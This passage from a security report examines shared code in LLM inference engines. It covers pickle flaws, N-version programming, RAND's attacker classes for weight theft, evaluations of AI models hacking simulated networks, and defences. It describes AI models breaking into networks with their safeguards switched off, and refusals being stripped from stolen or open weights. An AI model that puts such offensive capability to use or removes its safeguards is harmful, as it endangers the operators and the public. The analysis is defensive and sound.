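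A lack of independent alternatives also limits how much varied software can help. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors who did not share code, a flaw in one would put only about a tenth of its machines at risk. But Bradner could find no more than about three realistic vendors, and so called the discussion "accurate but irrelevant". AI serving has more than three engines, but they don't meet Bradner's condition of not sharing code, because SGLang's developers adapted code from vLLM, and most engines depend on PyTorch and CUDA.

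An operator with two engines also has to follow security notices and releases for both, and test every model on each. A large company can manage this, but a small one would probably fall behind on both engines.

### Which attacks variety hinders

In October 2007 a group of experts met to advise the US Air Force, which planned to install almost identical software on its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider wrote up the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), which divides attacks into three kinds because uniform software affects each differently.

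A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the person who set up the machine. Uniform software helps here, since experts can prepare one safe setup and copy it everywhere. Model serving has several dangers of this kind, such as SGLang servers with no access keys. Better defaults would have protected more of these operators than a choice of engines would. But Birman and Schneider assumed the standard setup would be safe. SGLang's official serving examples opened the server to every network interface, so every operator who followed them made the same mistake.

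A technology attack exploits a flaw in the program itself, such as the pickle flaws or the memory error in FFmpeg. Uniform software makes these attacks worse, as Geer and colleagues argued.

A trust attack starts from one compromised machine and exploits other machines' trust in it. Variety helps the attacker here, because an intruder has more ways into a group of machines if they all have different flaws, and can then move on to the rest. vLLM's old engine was vulnerable to trust attacks because its secondary machines unpickled whatever the primary machine sent. As a remedy, Birman and Schneider proposed reducing the trust between machines.

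The experts thought configuration mistakes were the most common cause of break-ins but had no data to confirm it. They also warned that a state is unlikely to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works. The attacks on record are therefore a poor guide to what a state would do once operators had fixed the obvious weaknesses.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that the best choice was uniform software combined with automated diversity, in which a tool randomly changes each copy of a program without changing what the program does. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on each machine. An attack that relies on a particular address will then usually crash the program instead of taking it over.

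These methods are much cheaper than running several engines, but they do little for the weakness that has recurred most often in those engines. The workshop report notes that they do not cover interpreted languages, and Python is one. A malicious pickle file works no matter where the program's data sits in memory. Randomised addresses can help against memory errors like FFmpeg's, as long as attackers cannot find out the addresses.

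### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Variety protects operators only if different programs have different flaws. Engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. If each program fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together only once in a million.

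Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

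Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together, and the researchers rejected, with 99 per cent confidence, the assumption that failures were independent. Voting in groups of three reduced the average failure rate about 17-fold, from 0.07 per cent of inputs to 0.004 per cent. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.00015 per cent or lower, so the actual rate was more than 25 times as high.

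The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis and three former students. Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed the method. The critics objected that Knight and Leveson's programmers had worked casually and tested too little. They cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote the same program, each in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

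Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates, and that the six-language study had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults also leaves out many of the joint failures, which came from different mistakes in unrelated parts of the programs that happened to affect the same inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines those faults in detail.

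A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, although one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. Its programs failed more often (on 0.6 per cent of inputs on average), and groups of three failed on 0.02 per cent. That is only about twice what independence would predict, so the size of the effect varies. Another critic, Michael Lyu, still called the matter debatable in Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson's narrow claim that independence cannot be taken for granted is right, but their data also show that separate versions still offer some benefit.

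Inference engines are probably less independent than the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote, because the engines copy code from each other and the students did not. Even without copying, people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Similarly, LMDeploy and LMCache both checked a message's type only after pickle had rebuilt it.

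Knight and Leveson measured failure rates on random inputs, so those rates do not apply to break-ins, where an attacker chooses the inputs. The attacker can use a different input against each engine, and an attacker who knows one flaw in each of two engines can attack both, even if the engines have no flaws in common.

Voting would not protect the weights either, because each engine needs its own copy. It might show that one engine was giving wrong or altered answers, but even that could be difficult, since engines arrange their arithmetic differently and small rounding differences can change a model's output. Knight and Leveson had to give all their students the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because harmless rounding differences had looked like failures in an earlier experiment.

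Cost has always been the main practical objection to writing several versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have greatly reduced that cost and that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program. But if one model writes all the versions, or several models trained on the same public code do, the versions may share more mistakes than the 27 student-written versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Somebody would need to repeat the experiment with model-written versions before relying on them.

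### How concentrated AI serving is

Majidi and colleagues measured which engines developers use by searching GitHub for Python files that import one of five frameworks. They then removed projects that were unpopular or inactive, had only one contributor, or had fewer than 100 commits.

| Framework | Projects found | Projects after filtering | GitHub stars, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 7,057 | 1,821 | 56,300 |
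| SGLang | 315 | 54 | 17,200 |
| FlashInfer | 371 | 52 | 3,600 |
| LMDeploy | 463 | 45 | 6,900 |
| TensorRT-LLM | 70 | 15 | 13,200 |

vLLM accounts for about 92 per cent of the filtered total, although a few projects appear under more than one framework. Only 28 of its 1,821 projects also used another of the five, so very few developers run engines side by side.

This probably overstates vLLM's share of working servers. The researchers counted projects, and one project may run on no servers or on thousands. The search could miss operators who start an engine from a ready-made container, because they do not need to write a Python file that imports it. It also could not reach the private code of the largest AI companies. By GitHub stars, vLLM's share of the five is 58 per cent. On either measure it is above the 50 per cent limit that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems.

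*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code published with 52 open language models. The projects used 482 Python packages in total. Most packages appeared in only one project, but PyTorch appeared in more than 40. Of the 33 projects that listed the package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. A project that allows a flawed version may still be safe, because it may never call the faulty code. Many of the projects are research code from around 2021 and may differ a good deal from a modern serving stack.

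Liu and colleagues found that three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) contained 71 per cent of the 890 known flaws. This concentration may mostly reflect where researchers have looked, rather than how dangerous the packages are. TensorFlow alone accounted for 200 of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021, and Liu and colleagues found no significant link between how many models used a package and how many known flaws it had.

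A better example of shared risk in the study is CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in PyTorch's function for loading saved models. The flaw affected a loading method that people had thought safe. Switching from one engine to another would not have avoided it if both used that function.

Even frameworks that look unrelated may use the same functions to load models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, in many cases because loading them could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of these models mentioned in 5,040 GitHub projects and traced how 817 projects used them. Projects built on six frameworks, including Keras, TensorFlow and Ultralytics, often relied on the same few functions for downloading and loading models. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of where a model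 came from or whether anyone had altered it.

Some of this overlap follows from the study's design. All the models came from Hugging Face, so many projects would be expected to use its download function. A downloaded file is also harmless until a program loads it. Still, Nguyen and colleagues make a fair argument for concentration, since making a few shared functions safer could protect many frameworks at once.

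### The same risk, spread differently

Suppose each engine has a 10 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker in. This number is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody knows the real one.

If ten operators each have a 10 per cent chance of a break-in each year, they can expect an average of one break-in a year between them, whether they run separate engines or share one. If the engines are separate and fully independent, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one break-in during the year, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten operators are broken into. If they share an engine and any flaw in it exposes all of them, there is a 90 per cent chance of no break-ins and a 10 per cent chance that all ten are broken into. An insurer or a government therefore has good reason to fear the shared engine, even though it doesn't change any single operator's risk.

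The 10 per cent may depend on how many people use the engine. If popularity attracted enough attackers to raise it to 15 per cent, ten operators sharing that engine would expect 1.5 break-ins a year between them. If wider use led more people to find and fix flaws, lowering it to 5 per cent, they would expect 0.5. The evidence from 2026 is thin, but it does not suggest that the more popular engine was more dangerous. SGLang has far fewer users than vLLM, yet it had more unpatched flaws and the best-documented break-in.

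If a developer runs one secret set of weights on two independent engines, a thief needs to break into only one engine. Bradner's calculation does not apply here, because an attacker who gets into a tenth of the machines may still steal the whole model.

| One developer's arrangement | Chance per year that an attacker reaches the weights |
|---|---|
| One engine | 10% |
| Two independent engines, same weights | 19% |
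| Three independent engines, same weights | 27% |
| Two independent barriers, both of which must fail | 1% |
| Two barriers, with a fifth of each one's failures caused by a shared flaw | About 2.7% |
| Two barriers that always fail together | 10% |

The 19 per cent figure is the chance that at least one engine fails, since the chance that both hold is 0.9 times 0.9, or 81 per cent. If an attacker instead has to get through two barriers, the chance of success is 0.1 times 0.1, or 1 per cent.

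When two engines run side by side, a flaw in both adds no new way in, so shared flaws bring the risk down from 19 per cent towards 10. When one barrier stands behind another, shared flaws cancel much of the benefit of the second barrier. If they cause just a fifth of each barrier's failures, the attacker's chance of success rises from 1 per cent to about 2.7.

These figures treat attacks as random events within a single year. An attacker who gets through one barrier and stays hidden can wait for a flaw in the next, so the 1 per cent figure is too optimistic unless the developer notices the first break-in and removes the intruder.

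### Variety in the recorded cases

Differences in the software that operators ran limited some of the harm. The SGLang flaw used against NEAR AI did not affect companies that ran vLLM, as far as anyone knows, and LiteLLM's malicious releases did not reach companies that used another gateway. But variety helps only at the layer that contains the flaw. An operator who moved from vLLM to SGLang to escape ShadowMQ would have found a copy of the same mistake. Changing engines would not have removed the flaws in NVIDIA's driver, and the new engine might also have depended on Starlette.

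Sharing also made some repairs easier, most clearly in Starlette's case. ShadowMQ might not have happened if every engine had used one well-maintained messaging library with a safe format. But a mistake in that library would have exposed every engine, and they would all have depended on its maintainers for a fix.

A company running two engines side by side in 2026 would have been exposed to the flaws of both, including vLLM's faulty check of access keys and SGLang's unpatched weaknesses. A second engine is more useful if it is kept tested and ready but switched off. When CERT/CC published unpatched flaws in SGLang in May and July, an operator with vLLM in reserve could have switched to it until a fix came out. An engine that is not running adds almost no risk, although someone still has to keep it up to date.

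The cases support variety most clearly where an attacker has to get past more than one barrier. A reverse proxy such as nginx could stop an attack on Starlette before it reached a vulnerable server. A LiteLLM gateway in front of vLLM would have been weaker protection, because both programs use Starlette. A virtual machine around a container helps against flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, though less so if NVIDIA's software also divides the GPU between virtual machines.

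At NEAR AI, different developers made the hardware protection and the engine, but this variety did not help because an attacker who came in through the engine did not also have to get past the hardware protection.

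## What shared flaws mean for frontier model weights

NEAR AI served open models, so its intruder had no secret weights to take. For frontier developers, whose weights are secret, the danger from shared software depends largely on who is trying to steal the weights. Most discussion of weight theft uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, about who might try to steal weights, how they might do it and what protection would stop them.

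### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), meaning protection that would probably stop most attempts by that class.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
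| OC2, professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one state can fall into two of them. RAND estimated that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A developer therefore has to consider how badly a state wants its weights. Insiders don't fit the scale well. A disgruntled researcher has almost no budget, but RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate.

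RAND defined SL5 cautiously, as protection that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Nobody could reach it in 2024, when RAND thought it was not yet feasible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. RAND thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install.

The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The higher levels are informed guesses about what would work, since nobody had built an SL5 system to test.

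RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five attacker classes to the know-how behind a model, which a thief can sometimes learn from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### How feasible RAND rated each method

The 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and scores how feasible each is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These are the scores most relevant to shared software, with three routes through people and passwords for comparison.

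| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw, fix available but not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaw, not fully fixed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Deliberate tampering with machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
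| Tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The scores for zero-days separate the classes of attacker best. A lone professional is unlikely to have even one, a criminal syndicate can probably get one, and only states are likely to have a large supply. RAND considered the difference between having one and having a large supply to be one of kind as well as number. A few extra barriers and some monitoring software may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can probably get past them.

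These scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, so a 5 does not mean that a state could easily steal weights from a developer that had invested heavily in security. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needed other attacks to get them. The scores are rounded expert opinion from 2024, and most of the experts agreed that they were very unsure about machine-learning software in particular.

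### What frontier developers run

Frontier developers publish little about how they serve their models. The most direct public link between one of them and the engines described earlier is SGLang's GitHub page, which lists xAI as an adopter. The listing does not show which of xAI's models run on SGLang, which version the company uses or how much it has modified the code.

Other frontier developers describe building their own engines. Google runs its own models on its own chips. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it served its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Serving models on several kinds of chips, like running two engines, limits how far one flaw reaches but gives a thief more places to steal the same weights.

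An "in-house" engine can also start as a copy of someone else's code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, said in April 2025 that its private engine had begun as an early copy of vLLM and had since changed a great deal. A copy like that has the same repair problem as SGLang's pasted files. No developer with secret weights is publicly known to have done the same, but the public would not know if one had.

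A developer that really does write its own engine would not have the flaws in SGLang's code that CERT/CC published without a patch in May and July 2026. Outsiders also could not contribute deliberately weakened code to a private engine. But its programmers could still make the mistake behind ShadowMQ, as the developers of Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM seem to have done independently. Outside researchers would be unlikely to find that mistake, so the company would depend on its own reviewers to catch it before an attacker did.

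A private engine probably still depends on many of the shared layers described earlier, such as PyTorch, Linux, NVIDIA's driver and public web and media libraries. PyTorch's 2025 loading flaw was dangerous to programs that open model files from strangers, but a frontier developer's engine normally opens only files the company made. On a public service, a flaw in a media decoder would matter more, because the decoder constantly opens strangers' files.

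In one confirmed case, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a bug in redis-py, an open-source library for talking to the Redis database, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug also exposed some payment details of about 1.2 per cent of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. It was in the software around the model, and nothing suggests that it gave anyone access to the weights. But the case shows that a company with a private model can depend on the same library as thousands of small websites.

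Outsiders cannot tell how exposed a particular developer's weights are, because they don't know which process opens customers' files, whether that process can read the weights, whether the gateway and the engine share a web framework, or how quickly the company installs fixes. Developers have a fair reason to keep these details private, since they would help an attacker choose what to study. But without them, a developer's statement that it uses its own engine is very weak public evidence of safety.

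RAND thought weights need protection in five places: the public service, training, research, the company's internal use of the model, and installations that another organisation runs. Researchers want to try things quickly, and an open engine is convenient for that. A developer could serve customers from a carefully written private engine while its researchers loaded the same weights into vLLM for an experiment.

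### One flaw for many targets

RAND distinguishes a flaw that an attacker seeks out in one victim's systems from a flaw in software that nearly everyone runs. Flaws in common software are harder to find but much more valuable, because a state can use one in many operations at very little extra cost. This is mainly why shared code is a concern. The main restraint is that each use might reveal the flaw and make it useless in the other operations.

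EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, is the standard example. According to press reports that RAND cites, the US National Security Agency had it for years before the public learned of it. After it leaked, other attackers built it into WannaCry, a 2017 attack that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

RAND reports that a single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The top price is two and a half times an OC3 attacker's entire budget and a quarter of an OC4 attacker's. If the flaw worked against five developers, the cost per developer would fall to $500,000, which is half of the OC3 budget and a twentieth of the OC4 budget. For an OC5 operation, the full price is only 0.25% of the budget, so spreading it across developers saves almost nothing. The highest prices are for phones and other very well-defended products, and a flaw in an inference engine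 would probably cost far less.

Common software also lets an attacker prepare in private. A state can study a public library or a widely sold driver on its own machines for as long as it likes. It can do much less of that with an engine it has never seen, and the developer may notice any probing of its live service. Common software helps even an OC5 attacker, because money cannot fully make up for this lack of access. Common-cause failures also help an attacker with few zero-days, since one flaw in a library can defeat several barriers that share it.

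### A state with other ways in

The opposing view is that a state capable of stealing frontier weights does not need shared flaws to do it. RAND also supports this view, advising companies to expect capable attackers to have several unreported flaws at any time. Developers of OpenSSL, one of the most closely examined programs on the internet, reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years. An earlier RAND study found that zero-days stayed hidden for a median of about five years after they were first discovered. China requires researchers there to report new flaws to the state, so the government learns early of many that it did not have to find itself.

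If a state can find flaws in heavily reviewed public code, it can probably find them in a private engine that far fewer people have reviewed. It may not even need a software flaw. RAND scored tricking employees at 5 for all three stronger classes, and exposed credentials and bribes at 4 or 5. The recorded cases fit this fairly well. For example, the second attack on LiteLLM began with a leaked key.

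On this view, a developer that spends a year replacing shared code is addressing only one of many ways an attacker could reach the weights. RAND warns that extra protection against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

Using RAND's scores this way has two problems. First, they describe a company with SL1 protection, where passwords are left unsecured and many people can reach the weights. A developer that has tightened those controls may have closed the easy routes, which would make software flaws matter more. Second, the scale stops at 5, so an attack that was already easy could become ten times easier without its score changing. A row of 5s therefore can't be used to judge how much shared code contributes.

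Which view is right depends mostly on the class of attacker. The sceptics are largely right about an OC5 operation aimed at a single developer, where shared code still helps the attacker only by letting it prepare unseen. The cost argument is much stronger for OC4, because a state that runs a hundred operations a year on ordinary budgets will reuse whatever it can. Sharing may decide whether criminal groups attack at all, because they benefit from public exploit code and from known flaws that operators haven't fixed, and a private engine gives them neither. Most developers should expect far more attention from OC4 attackers and criminal groups than from an OC5 team.

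But this is a reason to reduce the shared code next to the weights more than a reason to write a private engine. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", where the attack surface is all the code that an outsider can reach. A large private engine also has a large attack surface.

### What AI has done to the cost of finding flaws

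RAND set its scores when finding and exploiting a new flaw took skilled people weeks or months. AI has since changed that, and the scores don't reflect the change.

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Earlier tests of this type had contained planted weaknesses, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had none and that security specialists had reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

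An amateur with RAND's $1,000 could afford nearly six median runs, but this comparison overstates what the amateur could do. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public model refuse such requests, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. No security team was watching the network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need live defenders because AI has outgrown simpler tests.

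The speed of the change is harder to dismiss. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier simulated network with 32 steps, and that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A frontier developer's most protected systems are presumably more like that category than like Zero Energy.

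OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability under its own safety policy. The company wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills, and AI has not improved equally at both. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

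The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic had given the model to selected companies so that they could secure their software. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, so part of the increase may be due to money and attention. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

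Curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, is a good test of Mythos Preview because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Both save human time, which small projects often lack.

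Two of the companies also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This makes it less reliable to prioritize repairs by severity score, an approach that had already worked badly for operators with Starlette and FFmpeg.

### Who gains from cheaper searching

Shared code can help defenders a great deal, because one search and one repair serve every user. Linux's developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*), and every frontier developer that runs Linux can install those fixes. A company has to search its private code itself, but frontier developers can do this with models that nobody else has yet.

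Attackers gain most from delays in applying fixes. They can see from a published fix where the flaw was, and AI now helps them turn that knowledge into an attack faster. A delay like the five months between FFmpeg's repair and vLLM's was an acceptable risk when few people could write a reliable attack from a memory error, but it is much riskier now. Epoch AI expected that wide access to models that can write such attacks would force everyone to install fixes much faster.

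If AI makes new flaws much cheaper to find, a state saves less by using one flaw on many targets that share code. But if AI makes known flaws usable within hours, sharing becomes riskier, because a developer that depends on long chains of other people's packages stays exposed for longer than an attacker needs.

Safeguards on the strongest models slow this down for ordinary criminals. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Criminals can get around such refusals by using open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI found these models four months behind the best closed ones on one measure of hacking ability and about seven months behind on The Last Ones. A long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude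 Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the lag held, open models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, but AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less inventive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (not the Dutch centre that warned about Starlette) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means such as exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

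Both observations support the view that shared code is a minor part of the problem, at least for now. They also fit Birman and Schneider's warning about subtle and obvious attacks, so the pattern may change as companies fix the basics. Even so, after AISI's result, the British centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

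This progress also raises the value of the weights. GPT-6 Astra refuses most hacking requests from customers, and OpenAI can monitor and close their accounts. A thief with the weights would need no account and could strip out the refusals, as someone had done with the DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect. A state that stole such a model could also use it to find more flaws.

### How well protected developers say they are

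No frontier developer appears to have claimed SL5. Their statements mostly describe security measures or the attackers they aim to stop, so placing them on RAND's scale takes some guesswork.

OpenAI's security measures are among the most recent. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls, at a time when it could not rule out that its coming Astra model would reach the company's Critical level. The measures for the September release included stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encrypting checkpoints, like encrypting disks, does little against an intruder inside the engine. It is unclear from either measure which of RAND's attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

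Anthropic has been more explicit about which attackers it defends against. The security standard it put into effect in May 2025 aimed to protect weights from criminal groups, most insiders and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. The standard, which is roughly RAND's SL3, did not cover the attackers that matter most here, states that specifically target the company with new methods or recruited insiders. Anthropic has released far more capable models since then, so its protection may have changed.

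Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's security levels directly since 2025, recommending a minimum level for each dangerous ability a model might have. Outsiders can learn from these recommendations how much security the company thinks a model needs, but not whether the company has reached that level.

Independent confirmation is even scarcer. RAND came closest in 2024, when it listed urgent measures such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people reach them. Most were feasible within about a year, and RAND wrote that frontier companies had not yet implemented them comprehensively. That judgement is more than two years old, but it suggests that these companies still had basic security work to finish, in addition to defending against exotic threats.

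### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

There appears to be no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights through serving software. The July 2026 flaw in SGLang could send out a model's weights, but nobody has reported its use against a model whose weights are secret.

Two well-known leaks of model weights came through people who were allowed to have them, so better serving software would not have prevented either one. RAND counts Meta's LLaMA in 2023 as a certain case of a leading model escaping its developer's control, and a Mistral model in 2024 as an arguable one. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and copies soon appeared on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

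The lack of reported thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen frontier weights, because criminals usually want to be paid and so have to tell someone what they hold. Lapsus$ advertised Mercor's data within days of the LiteLLM attack. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about states, because copying a model leaves the original in place, and the developer would have nothing to notice if a state used its copy quietly. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

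## Repairing shared code and limiting a breach

Developers can fix flaws in shared serving software, which protects everyone who runs the code but usually depends on maintainers they don't employ. They can also set up their own systems so that an intruder who exploits a flaw gains little. This protects only the company that does the work, but it helps even against flaws nobody has found yet.

### Formats that carry only data

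The surest repair for a pickle flaw is to replace pickle with a format that cannot store instructions. JSON and msgpack work for messages. For weights, many projects use safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face. A safetensors file begins with a short list of each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without having to execute anything in the file.

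Messages that contain tensors take more work, because JSON is bulky for large arrays and msgpack needs a rule for packing tensors. Developers can send the settings in msgpack and attach the tensor as raw bytes along with its shape, but they have to write and test this code at both ends of every link.

A program that reads a data-only format can still have bugs. JPEG 2000 images contain no instructions, yet FFmpeg's decoder for them had a memory error that could let an attacker run code. Simple formats reduce this risk because the code that reads them is short. A safe format doesn't protect a program that falls back to pickle for older files, as SGLang did when loading weights. Operators can convert old files, but converting a pickle file means loading it once, so they should do it on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

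### Authenticated links and safe defaults

Projects that keep pickle can at least check who sent each message, as TensorRT-LLM does. A separate certificate for each machine takes more work to manage than one shared key, but it lets the operator revoke one machine's access and control which machines may send which messages. Authentication is a weaker repair than changing the format, because an intruder on a permitted machine can still send malicious pickle data.

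Defaults matter because many developers never change them. Nguyen and colleagues found more than 21,000 places in public code that used Hugging Face models a scanner had flagged as unsafe. The developers often switched off a safeguard or relied on a framework with a permissive default. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub projects, and other people had trained 24 more models from it. A flag doesn't mean the file is malicious, but a framework that refused unsafe loading unless the developer allowed it would protect these projects without anyone having to read a warning.

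Safe defaults for an inference engine also have to cover the address it listens on and the examples in its installation guide. For instance, an engine could refuse to start on a public address without an access key. As with SGLang's pickle setting, though, this change might break some existing installations.

### Finding every copy

A software bill of materials lists a program's components in a form that scanners can read. To include bundled libraries such as OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg, operators have to make the list from the files in the finished container instead of from declared dependencies.

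To find pasted source code, maintainers need to search for similar functions, as Woo and colleagues did, because developers usually edit what they copy. It also helps, and takes little effort, to record where each copied file came from and which version was taken. SGLang's "Adapted from vLLM" comment gave the source but not the version. With both, a script could have warned SGLang's developers whenever the original changed or someone published a flaw in it.

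To catch a mistake that two teams made separately, a project needs an automatic check for the dangerous operation itself, such as passing network data to pickle. It can run the check on every proposed change and reject those that fail. The check can catch mistakes by contributors who haven't read the advice in SGLang's contributor guide, but the developers would first have to repair or exempt existing uses.

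Longer inventories also produce more false alarms, such as a warning about FFmpeg on a text-only server. Removing unused software, as Unstructured did, avoids these alarms.

### Fuzzing vLLM and SGLang

Fuzzing tests a program by sending it large numbers of generated inputs and checking for misbehaviour, so it can find mistakes that nobody has yet written a rule for. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for inference engines.

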